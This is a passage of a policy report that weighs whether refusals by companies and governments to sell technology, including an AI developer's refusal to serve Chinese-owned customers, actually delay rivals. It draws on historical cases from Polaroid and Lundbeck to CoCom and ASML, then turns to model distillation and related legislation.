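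Part of the gap in this comparison may come from other firms catching up, since firms that cited foreign patents were probably the more advanced ones and Chinese patenting was booming. But Kong and colleagues also found that the affected firms cited fewer foreign patents after Google's exit, as one would expect if they had trouble finding those patents.

Zheng and Wang studied Beijing's block on all of Google's services, which began on 1 June 2014 and was not Google's choice. They compared inventors in China with similar inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, using patents filed in the United States. After the block, the inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell. The study is evidence of a search engine's value to inventors, but it measures the effect of government censorship, so it is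 weak evidence about the effects of Google's own decision in 2010.

Google's refusal and Beijing's response therefore seem to have both helped and hurt China. A Chinese company took over most of the market, but some Chinese researchers and firms did worse work. The same could happen with AI models if Chinese replacements are good enough for most customers but not for the most advanced ones.

### Polaroid in South Africa

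Under apartheid, black South Africans had to carry a passbook, a photo identity document that helped the police control where they lived and worked. Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras and film, sold its products in the country through an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch. In October 1970 two black Polaroid employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, demanded that the company leave South Africa and called for a boycott.

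Polaroid answered in January 1971 with what it called an experiment. It banned sales to the South African government, including the army and police, but kept selling to private customers and promised better pay and training at its distributors, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*.

The South African government did not depend much on Polaroid for its passbook photographs. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) cites Polaroid employees who wrote in 1971 that 10% of them used the company's film. The protesters' group, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970), wrote that Polaroid had admitted to about 20%.

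Much of the argument concerned the ID-2, a machine that could photograph up to 200 people an hour and seal each picture in a plastic card that was hard to forge. The employees counted 65 in South Africa, 52 with private companies and 13 with the military. A journalist reported a local price of $7,200, at which all 65 would have cost less than half a million dollars. Jelonnek searched for a passbook made with an ID-2 but found none.

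Polaroid's ban also failed to keep its film from the South African government. Thomas Wyman, a Polaroid vice president, admitted to a US House committee in 1971 that the government could still get film for its machines indirectly. In 1977 it became public that Frank & Hirsch had been selling the government Polaroid film for passbooks, against Polaroid's policy. On 21 November that year, Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*.

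Polaroid's departure did not end the passbooks either. South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986, as Mait notes in *Polaroid’s Experiment in South Africa*. Kodak, a much larger film company, kept selling there until it announced its own departure in November 1986. Its South African business made up far less than 1% of its $10 billion in worldwide sales, a spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*. There is no sign that the government ever ran short of photographs. Polaroid may have had more influence on other American companies than on South Africa.

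### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

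Unit 8200 had apparently left before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's decision, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. An Israeli official told reporters that Microsoft's decision would not harm the military's operations. That is plausible, though an official would probably say so in any case, because only a few companies can store so much data and two of them, Amazon and Google, already had a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

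That contract makes a further refusal less likely. When Israel awarded it in 2021, finance ministry officials said its terms barred the two companies from cutting off service because of boycott pressure. A customer that fears refusal can protect itself in advance, as Israel had done with its remaining suppliers.

Microsoft's refusal forced the unit to move an enormous archive quickly and cut it off from AI services it had built into its work. But I know of no evidence that the unit stopped recording or searching calls.

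### Drugs for executions

Until 2010, most American states that used lethal injection began executions with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Hospira, the only company that made it for the American market, planned to move production to Italy. In January 2011 it abandoned the drug because the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. The Italian government therefore helped cause the first shortage.

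States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative. Lundbeck was the only company selling the injectable form in the United States. On 1 July 2011 it announced that it would ship the drug only through a single specialist distributor, review every order, and turn away prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Later that year Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn, an American company, and made the restrictions part of the deal. In December 2011 the European Union also began to require permission for exports of such drugs.

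Lundbeck's refusal took about two years to have its full effect, because prisons had stocks of pentobarbital. Texas, which executes more people than any other state, used pentobarbital from a regular manufacturer until its supply expired in September 2013. The state then bought the drug from a compounding pharmacy, a small business that mixes medicines to order.

States that could not find such a pharmacy tried weaker drugs, and several turned to the sedative midazolam. In Oklahoma in April 2014, Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began, and in Arizona that July, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die. The makers of these drugs then restricted them too. When Pfizer did so in May 2016, the New York Times reported that more than 20 American and European drug companies had already adopted similar limits, and that Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source.

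Executions fell from 43 in 2012 to 20 in 2016, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The shortage explains part of the drop, since several states postponed executions for lack of drugs. But juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and courts halted executions in some states for other reasons. The effect did not last. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, South Carolina brought back the firing squad in 2025, and the national total rose above 40 again that year.

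The refusals were clearly more effective because few companies made the drugs. When Lundbeck refused, a prison could not simply buy from a competitor, and by 2016 it could not buy any of the usual drugs from a regular manufacturer. This resembles the earlier delay calculation, in which each additional refusal adds more time than the one before. But the effect was limited because prisons needed so little. Texas uses five grams of pentobarbital for an execution, so one willing pharmacist can supply the state for years.

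### How closely does an AI model resemble these products?

In all four cases the effect depended mostly on how good the next-best option was. Amazon's cloud could do what Microsoft's did, and other film could do what Polaroid's did, so those refusals achieved little directly. Baidu was a poor replacement for Google in finding foreign research, and midazolam was a poor replacement for pentobarbital, so those refusals hurt the customers. An American AI developer that refuses a customer who needs help with routine letters is in Polaroid's position. One that refuses a customer who needs the best coding model may be closer to Google's, since ByteDance's engineers kept paying for Claude even though they had other models.

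Middlemen weakened companies' refusals to sell physical goods. Polaroid's distributor ignored the company's policy for years, and in 2017 the American drug wholesaler McKesson sued Arkansas, saying that prison officials had misled it to obtain a drug for executions. Resellers of Claude accounts weaken refusals in the same way. But Polaroid could not take back film it had shipped, and Lundbeck had to wait for prisons' stocks to expire, while a company that sells hosted access can end it the same day. Customers cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not asked yet, though they can download an open model as insurance and keep it indefinitely.

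Software is also harder to withhold when it has many customers. Microsoft had to examine one very large customer, and Lundbeck's distributor had to check orders from a limited number of hospitals and prisons. An AI developer has millions of accounts and knows little about most of them. Software rivals can also expand much faster than drug factories can. Baidu took on millions of Google's users within months.

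How much a refused customer needs also matters. An engineer who wants help with code needs only one account, much as a prison needs only five grams of an execution drug. A company that wants to train its own model on another model's answers needs millions of exchanges, which are harder to hide.

The market for AI models rarely resembles the market for pentobarbital in 2011, when Lundbeck was the only company making the drug. It comes closest when a single developer has a capability that nobody else sells, as Anthropic briefly did with Mythos's hacking skills. Lundbeck remained the only maker because few companies wanted to start producing an old drug with small sales, but AI developers have strong incentives to match a rival's capability and sell it.

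## What happened when governments denied technology to rivals?

Governments can enforce a refusal better than companies can, but most American denials since the 1970s kept products from their buyers only briefly, because foreign companies sold something similar. Denial worked better against Soviet computing and Chinese chipmaking, where few companies could make the products and those companies' governments mostly agreed to block sales.

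The usual obstacle to denying a rival technology is that the rival can get it elsewhere. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had "foreign availability" if a restricted country could freely get it outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that an American control would be ineffective. The government was then supposed to drop its licence requirement unless the president judged that doing so would endanger national security. A government can stop its own companies from filling the gap when one of them withholds a product, but it has little power over foreign companies.

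### Pipelayers and turbines for the Soviet Union

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The project needed pipelayers, which are tractors that lower pipe into a trench, and compressors to keep the gas moving. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan suspended licences for sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric lost a $175 million order for turbine parts, and Caterpillar could not deliver 200 pipelayers worth $80 million. Caterpillar's licence had already forbidden the use of those pipelayers on the export pipeline (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, 1982).

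A Caterpillar spokesman told Multinational Monitor (1982), "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu." Komatsu, a Japanese company, made similar machines. Japan's export bank let Komatsu complete a sale to the Soviet Union in February 1982, and by October the company had contracts for 900 pipelayers.

Caterpillar had 85% of pipelayer sales to the Soviet Union and Komatsu had 15% before President Carter imposed the first controls on this equipment in 1978. By 1983 the shares had reversed, according to Caterpillar's account in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983). Caterpillar opposed the sanctions and had a reason to stress its losses, but Komatsu's orders support its account. In March 1983, four months after Reagan lifted the ban, Komatsu announced a Soviet order for 500 more pipelayers at $210 million. They were priced at $420,000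 each, compared with $400,000 in the order Caterpillar lost, so the Soviet Union seems to have replaced its main supplier at almost the same price.

The turbines were harder to replace, because the French, Italian, West German and British companies building the compressors all relied on General Electric's patents. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. The allies refused to comply. France used a 1959 requisition law to make Dresser France, an American subsidiary, fulfil its contract for 21 compressors, and Britain ordered four companies to honour theirs. Washington punished the companies that shipped equipment, then lifted the controls in November in return for joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union.

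The administration estimated that the controls would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate hearing that a significant delay was unlikely, because the Soviet Union could combine the European turbines already available with its own. In *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA also expected that new gas deliveries could begin in late 1984 through existing pipelines, and gas did start to flow under the new contracts that year. The government estimated American companies' lost exports at $300 million to $600 million over three years. *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), which drew on interviews with business people and officials, put the measurable costs well above the government's estimates.

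### The grain embargo

Grain is not technology, but the embargo that Carter imposed in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, shows in unusual detail how other suppliers can replace embargoed goods. The US Department of Agriculture had expected the Soviet Union to import 34 million tonnes of grain in the 1979–80 marketing year, including 25 million from the United States. It forecast that the embargo would block 11 million tonnes and that other countries would replace only 2 million.

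Soviet grain imports instead reached a record 31 million tonnes. Washington counted Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community as cooperating, but they sold 13.4 million tonnes, more than the 9.5 million the department thought they would have sold without an embargo. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that other suppliers replaced about half of the embargoed grain in the first half of 1980 and nearly all of it in the second.

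The American share of Soviet grain imports fell from 74% in 1978–79 to 24% two years later, and recovered only to 34% in the year after Reagan lifted the embargo. Meanwhile, the American share of the world grain market rose by two percentage points, presumably because American farmers sold to customers that other exporters had stopped supplying. Supporters of the embargo argued that it had cost the Soviet Union as much as $1 billion in higher prices. Critics replied that lower prices on some of its other purchases had largely offset this.

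### Satellites and the return of a lost market

The satellite case is harder to interpret. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. American companies helped investigate this failure and an earlier one, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice had improved Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites back under the State Department's munitions rules, known as ITAR, effective March 1999. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets and slowed sales to other countries.

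The American share of the market then fell, although the size of the fall depends on the measure. An official or executive quoted by Via Satellite (2000) said that American manufacturers had won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The 2000 figure covers few contracts, because the industry places only a few dozen orders a year. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that the American share of revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said Chinese rockets could launch because they contained no controlled American parts.

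According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, an industry study blamed the new export rules for hurting American satellite makers, while the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. In Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, called the market share "permanently lost". But in 2013, with the rules still in force, American manufacturers had 69% of world revenue, more than before 1999.

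Hoffner uses this recovery to argue that people overstated the harm. The industry records revenue at launch, often three or more years after the order, so much of the 63% came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules also applied. The telecommunications crash of 2001 bankrupted several American space companies. And Thales's most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts whose makers had neglected to get licences.

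This is good evidence against a permanent loss but weaker evidence against a temporary one. The low share in 2002–05 comes from satellites ordered around and soon after the 1999 change, when the rules should have hurt most. In a government survey, American space companies estimated that licensing problems cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. The rules were meant to slow China's development of rockets and missiles, but nobody seems to have measured how much they did, and Hoffner recommends studying it.

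### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the American government let companies export strong encryption only in limited cases, partly because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Its allies were less strict. CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, stopped restricting mass-market encryption software in 1991, but the United States kept its own rules (Koops 2005, *Crypto Law Survey*).

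Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, searched the web, trade magazines and specialist mailing lists for foreign alternatives to American encryption products. They found 805 from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

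One company that benefited was Germany's Brokat, which offered banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers had. It took half of the European internet-banking market, according to a 1998 report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues reprint. Brokat had used encryption to enter a much larger market, so encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue. An AI developer that refuses a customer one capability could lose other business in the same way.

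Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products also doesn't measure how many people used them. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated world markets, and that some foreign products were less secure than labeled, which customers had no way to check.

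According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the U.S. government eased its limits on encryption exports in 1996, 1998 and 1999, and simplified exports further in January 2000. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) followed up the 1999 survey and described products on sale or free to download all over the world. Foreign developers evidently did not need strict American controls to enter the market, so the controls may explain only part of the growth that Hoffman and colleagues found.

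### Armed drones

In 1987, the United States and other governments made an informal agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, to limit the spread of missiles. For years the United States interpreted the agreement as also covering large drones and refused to sell armed ones to nearly everyone, but China was not a member.

According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States supplied only one country in those years. Iraq and the United Arab Emirates turned to Chinese drones after failing to complete deals for American Predators, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted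 in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019), thought the Chinese models were less capable but available to almost any state that wanted them.

Turkey has overtaken China in armed drone sales. CNAS (2024) counted 69 sales by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018, of which Turkey made 65%, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkey had tried to buy armed drones from the United States, and relied on its own industry after Washington refused. The refusal therefore helped create the competitor that now sells the most.

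Other causes mattered too. *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), which covers the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019, found that security threats such as terrorism were among the reasons countries sought them. Chinese drones were also cheaper. The missile rules can't have been the only obstacle to American sales, because the United States still sold few armed drones after it loosened its reading of the agreement in July 2020.

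The refusals may have served another American aim by making it harder for adversaries to study advanced drones. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* explains that officials worried this would happen if the drones were sold abroad. But if the aim was to limit drone warfare, the refusals failed. By March 2025, 48 states operated large armed drones, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department loosened its rules again that September, partly to make American companies more competitive.

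### Uranium enrichment

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched in the isotope that splits easily. Until the 1970s, reactors in Western countries depended almost entirely on enrichment plants owned by the American government. In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because it had already promised all its capacity, and it made some existing foreign contracts conditional. This was a shortage rather than a denial, since it affected American customers too. But a foreign power company could still conclude, as it might after a denial, that its only supplier might fail to deliver.

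The decision affected reactors that Brazil had planned, and in 1975 Brazil agreed to buy both reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. Eurodif, a French-led consortium, opened a large enrichment plant in 1979. By the mid-1980s the United States had roughly half of a market it had once had almost to itself.

The 1974 decision explains only part of this loss, although critics of American nuclear policy often blame it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to develop enrichment together in 1970, and France had set up Eurodif in 1973. The European plants were therefore coming anyway, and the American decision mainly helped them find customers.

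### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

Western governments cooperated more successfully on computers. In 1949 they set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which had 17 members at its peak. Members agreed on lists of goods that none would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Nearly every company that made advanced computers was in a member country.

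France defied Reagan over the pipeline but still cooperated to a limited extent, Hardt and Gold report. It spent six months debating the sale of a French electronic system for controlling the gas flow, and approved it only after changing the order to keep certain computer technologies from the Soviet Union.

Soviet computers trailed Western ones by many years. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy the IBM System/360, which had first been delivered in 1965. The Soviet bloc started producing its copies in the early 1970s, about seven years behind IBM. A 1985 US government report estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 15 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. It attributed much of the Soviet progress to Western equipment and designs that the Soviet Union had bought or stolen.

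CoCom caused only part of the lag that these figures measure. Soviet factories would probably have lagged without an embargo, because they had little reason to replace products that the state would buy anyway. The Soviet Union also chose to copy IBM, which meant following an older design, despite opposition from Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer. The embargo may have added a few years to the lag, but it is hard to say how many.

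Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the best-known scandal, which came to light in 1987, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kellman's *The Crumbling Embargo* notes that the allies' machinery trade with the Soviet bloc had grown rapidly in the 1960s while the United States kept stricter controls of its own. Agreement on a short list of militarily important goods therefore lasted for decades, while Washington's attempts to restrict other goods mostly cost American companies sales.

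### ASML's lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print chip patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019 after American officials pressed it to block the sale. ASML has not delivered an EUV machine to China since.

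In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands went further and began restricting some less advanced chipmaking equipment as well. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that five companies (three American, one Dutch and one Japanese) make the vast majority of advanced equipment. He added that no one can design American technology out of the supply chain, so American law can also reach chips made abroad.

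Chinese manufacturers partly got around the restriction. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on ASML's older machines, which China could still buy. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had started mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. Printing such fine patterns on older machines takes more steps, which makes Chinese chips expensive. China also stocked up on machines before the rules tightened, and it provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

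ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a Dutch newspaper in December 2024 that the lack of EUV would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. A year later, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated the light it needed but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TSMC was selling chips made with EUV in 2019, so a first working chip in 2030 would put China about 11 years behind, and China might need several more years to make chips in quantity.

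Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, made the main opposing argument, that China would develop its own machines if it couldn't buy them. The prototype supports him, but it doesn't mean the denial failed, because a decade is a long time in chipmaking. Another objection is that the denial has achieved little in AI so far. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's host, supported the American chip controls in 2022 but had doubts in 2026, because Chinese models were perhaps only three to six months behind. McGuire replied that the controls become more restrictive as leading models need more computing power. China can partly make up for its poor chips by building more of them or renting foreign ones, so a ten-year lag in machines can produce a much smaller lag in models.

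### The conditions that went with success

The table compares these cases with the two ways of supplying an AI model. The last column gives rough estimates. "Service" means anything the customer has to keep getting from the seller.

| Product | Other suppliers | Ease of copying | Need for continuing service | Allied agreement | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline equipment, 1981–82 | Komatsu, European turbine makers | Moderate | Low, mostly spare parts | No, allies ordered companies to deliver | Probably months, two years at most |
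| Satellites, from 1999 | A few, mainly European | Hard | Low after launch | No | Unknown |
| Encryption, 1990s | Hundreds | Very easy | Almost none | Little after 1991 | Perhaps a few years for mass-market software |
| Armed drones, to 2020 | China, then Turkey | Moderate | Some, for parts and training | Partial, without China | A few years |
| Uranium enrichment, 1974 | European and Soviet plants | Very hard | High, for regular refuelling | No | About five years |
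| Computers under CoCom | Few outside the member countries | Hard | Some, for parts | Mostly | Perhaps a few years |
| EUV lithography, from 2019 | None | Very hard | High, for parts and engineers | Yes | Seven years so far |
| Hosted frontier models | Two American rivals, Chinese models months behind | Partial, through distillation | Very high | No | Weeks to a few months if one company refuses |
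| Open weights | Any computer that holds a copy | Free | None | Too late after release | None |

There are too few cases to separate the effects of the conditions. EUV machines, for example, are so hard to copy that only one company makes them, and the Netherlands could deny them to China without asking many other countries to do the same. But the number of suppliers seems to matter most. In every case where a willing foreign company already sold a good substitute, the buyer got it within a few years, and sometimes within weeks.

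A customer's need for continuing service seems to matter less than one might expect, because it lets a seller cut the customer off quickly but doesn't stop another seller from taking over. A nuclear power station can't run for long without new fuel, yet European enrichment plants still took much of the American market. McGuire sees an advantage in having Chinese developers use American cloud computers, because Washington could shut off their access at once, while a ban on selling chips would take years to have its full effect. Mallaby answered that nobody can cut off Chinese developers without knowing which accounts are theirs. A company that sells a hosted model could also end access at once, but it too would need to know which accounts to close.

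Hosted models are harder to copy than encryption but easier to copy than drones. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire" because AI is software with both civilian and military uses. Open weights resemble encryption in that anyone can copy them exactly, but distillation copies hosted models only in part.

The record also suggests that a government order adds most when a country has several good suppliers and foreign ones are poor, since the order can stop all the domestic suppliers at once. It seems to add less when one company's refusal would have about the same effect. The Soviet Union bought its pipelayers from two companies, and Reagan's order stopped only one, Caterpillar. The result would probably have been much the same if Caterpillar had refused on its own. ASML could have kept EUV machines from China without a Dutch government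 order if it had been willing to give up the sales.

Hosted frontier models come closest to this middle case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all serve the same customer, so Anthropic can remove only itself as a supplier, while Washington could remove all three. Neither can remove Qwen or Kimi, so how much either can achieve depends on foreign availability. The 1979 test gives different answers for different uses. Chinese models are already comparable in quality for many ordinary business tasks, and customers with enough chips can run their weights in any quantity. For finding and exploiting software flaws, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in government tests, a refusal still denies the customer better performance until a Chinese developer catches up.

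## Can one company's refusal change what other companies and governments do?

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers has not led its main American rivals to do the same. AI companies have had more influence on Washington, mostly by reporting attempts to copy their models and by warning about what the models can do. OpenAI's reports reached Congress alongside Anthropic's even though OpenAI sells to some Chinese-owned firms, so a company can apparently have this influence without refusing customers.

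A company's refusal could matter more through its influence on other companies than through its direct effect. In the earlier invented example, one company's refusal delayed a Chinese developer by two months, and refusals by all three American companies delayed it by ten. If the first refusal made it 25 percentage points more likely that both rivals would follow, it would add an average of two months' delay through its influence, as much as it caused directly. If copiers could move all their requests to companies that hadn't refused, the whole benefit would depend on the others following.

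### Did rivals follow?

After Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, its rivals mostly did the opposite. Google opened Gemini to Hong Kong, OpenAI and Google supplied Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, and Microsoft negotiated a larger sale to ByteDance. OpenAI blocked mainland developers more than a year before Anthropic's rule, so the rule can't have inspired that block.

The most likely case of one company imitating another came in June 2026, when Anthropic told Congress about Alibaba's alleged copying and OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over similar suspicions. OpenAI also reported the matter to the US government, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. One company may have alerted the other, or each may have become suspicious separately. Either way, OpenAI was responding to suspected copying, and a few weeks later it was defending sales to other Chinese-owned customers.

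Anthropic's rule changed how cloud companies sell its models. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that the company had not explained how it would enforce the rule through cloud resellers. Microsoft's Foundry service now collects the statement Anthropic requires about a buyer's organisation and country. But Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance. A developer can write its rule into a distributor's contract, but it can't impose that rule on its rivals.

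Rivals also have a commercial reason not to follow, because they gain some of the customers the first company refuses. In the invented third-country market, seller A's withdrawal raised the other American developers' share from 45% to 64%, so they had more to lose by withdrawing too. They would follow only if something else outweighed that loss, such as government pressure or a fear of copying.

### Shared defences and competition law

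American developers have cooperated more on detecting attempts to copy their models than on deciding whom to sell to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about attempted distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a wider agreement under which members share information about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, people who try to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities.

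Sharing the signs of a network of false accounts could help because a copier who loses accounts at one company can open them at another. If Anthropic passes on these signs, OpenAI can look for them before the copier has collected much. Speed matters because the networks Anthropic described replaced banned accounts within hours.

Competition law slows cooperation between AI companies. American law restricts agreements between competitors, and a court would weigh the benefits and harms of each exchange of information separately. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow exchanges about security would probably survive that review, but that cautious company lawyers limit them anyway. It cites Bloomberg's report that companies still shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what the rules allowed. Its author's organisation, the Law Reform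 Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement like the one they issued in 2014, which reassured companies that shared information about cyberattacks.

A company can normally choose its own customers, but courts may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers as an illegal boycott. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore can't safely promise each other to refuse Chinese-owned firms. Each has to decide alone, knowing that the others may take the business.

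A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would loosen these limits. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the bill would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith and, after giving written notice, coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

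This probably would not cover a joint refusal to serve all Chinese-owned customers. "Limiting deployment" might include keeping a model with strong hacking skills from them, but probably not an ordinary writing assistant. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that safeguards against competitors dividing up markets would remain. Google endorsed the bill, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not on the senator's list of supporters.

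Sharing information has not made the companies equally hard to copy. Google takes part, yet many copiers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. This may be partly because the most useful defences are changes to a company's own service. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that had helped copiers extract the model's reasoning (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Google can learn about the trick from Anthropic, but it has to build its own protection.

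### From company reports to American law

Anthropic published its accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February 2026, and OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China the same month. On 15 April Representative Huizenga and the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later, 58 days after Anthropic's post.

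In a memorandum the next day, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named.

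This sequence is good evidence that the companies' reports mattered. The White House said it had its own information, so officials might have acted without the reports, but probably not as fast. Just Security notes that the public debate had relied on disclosures by the companies targeted by the copying. The bill would partly fix this by requiring the government to identify the copiers within 180 days and publish a list. Officials would also have to decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The president could freeze their assets but would not have to.

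Company policy could also enter the law through the bill's definition of copying. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that the definition relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them, so a developer with strict terms might expose more of its users to federal penalties than a developer with loose ones, even if the users did the same thing.

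The government has been slower to impose penalties than to make accusations. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. A listing might not have achieved much. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company went on to release GLM-5.2.

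On 29 April, two House committees also opened an investigation into Americans' growing use of Chinese models. Their announcement, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), mentioned concern about unauthorised distillation. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) named two of the companies involved (Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor). A ban on Chinese models would return some domestic customers to American developers, and MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) warns that protecting those developers from competition might be part of the ban's appeal.

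Government action can delay Chinese developers far longer than one company's refusal. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to sources cited in The Business Times. Lobbying that made such a loss ten percentage points more likely would add about 18 days of delay on average, which is within the range of one week to two months that a lone refusal added in most of the earlier examples. It is unclear how much company lobbying contributed to the November rule on renting chips. Anthropic had argued for tighter chip controls for years, but the Megaspeed case also gave officials a reason to act.

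### How Anthropic's warnings hurt its own sales

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 had caused a "sea change" in Washington's AI policy. In early June the administration issued an executive order that set up officially voluntary testing of advanced models, though McGuire thought the testing was mandatory in practice.

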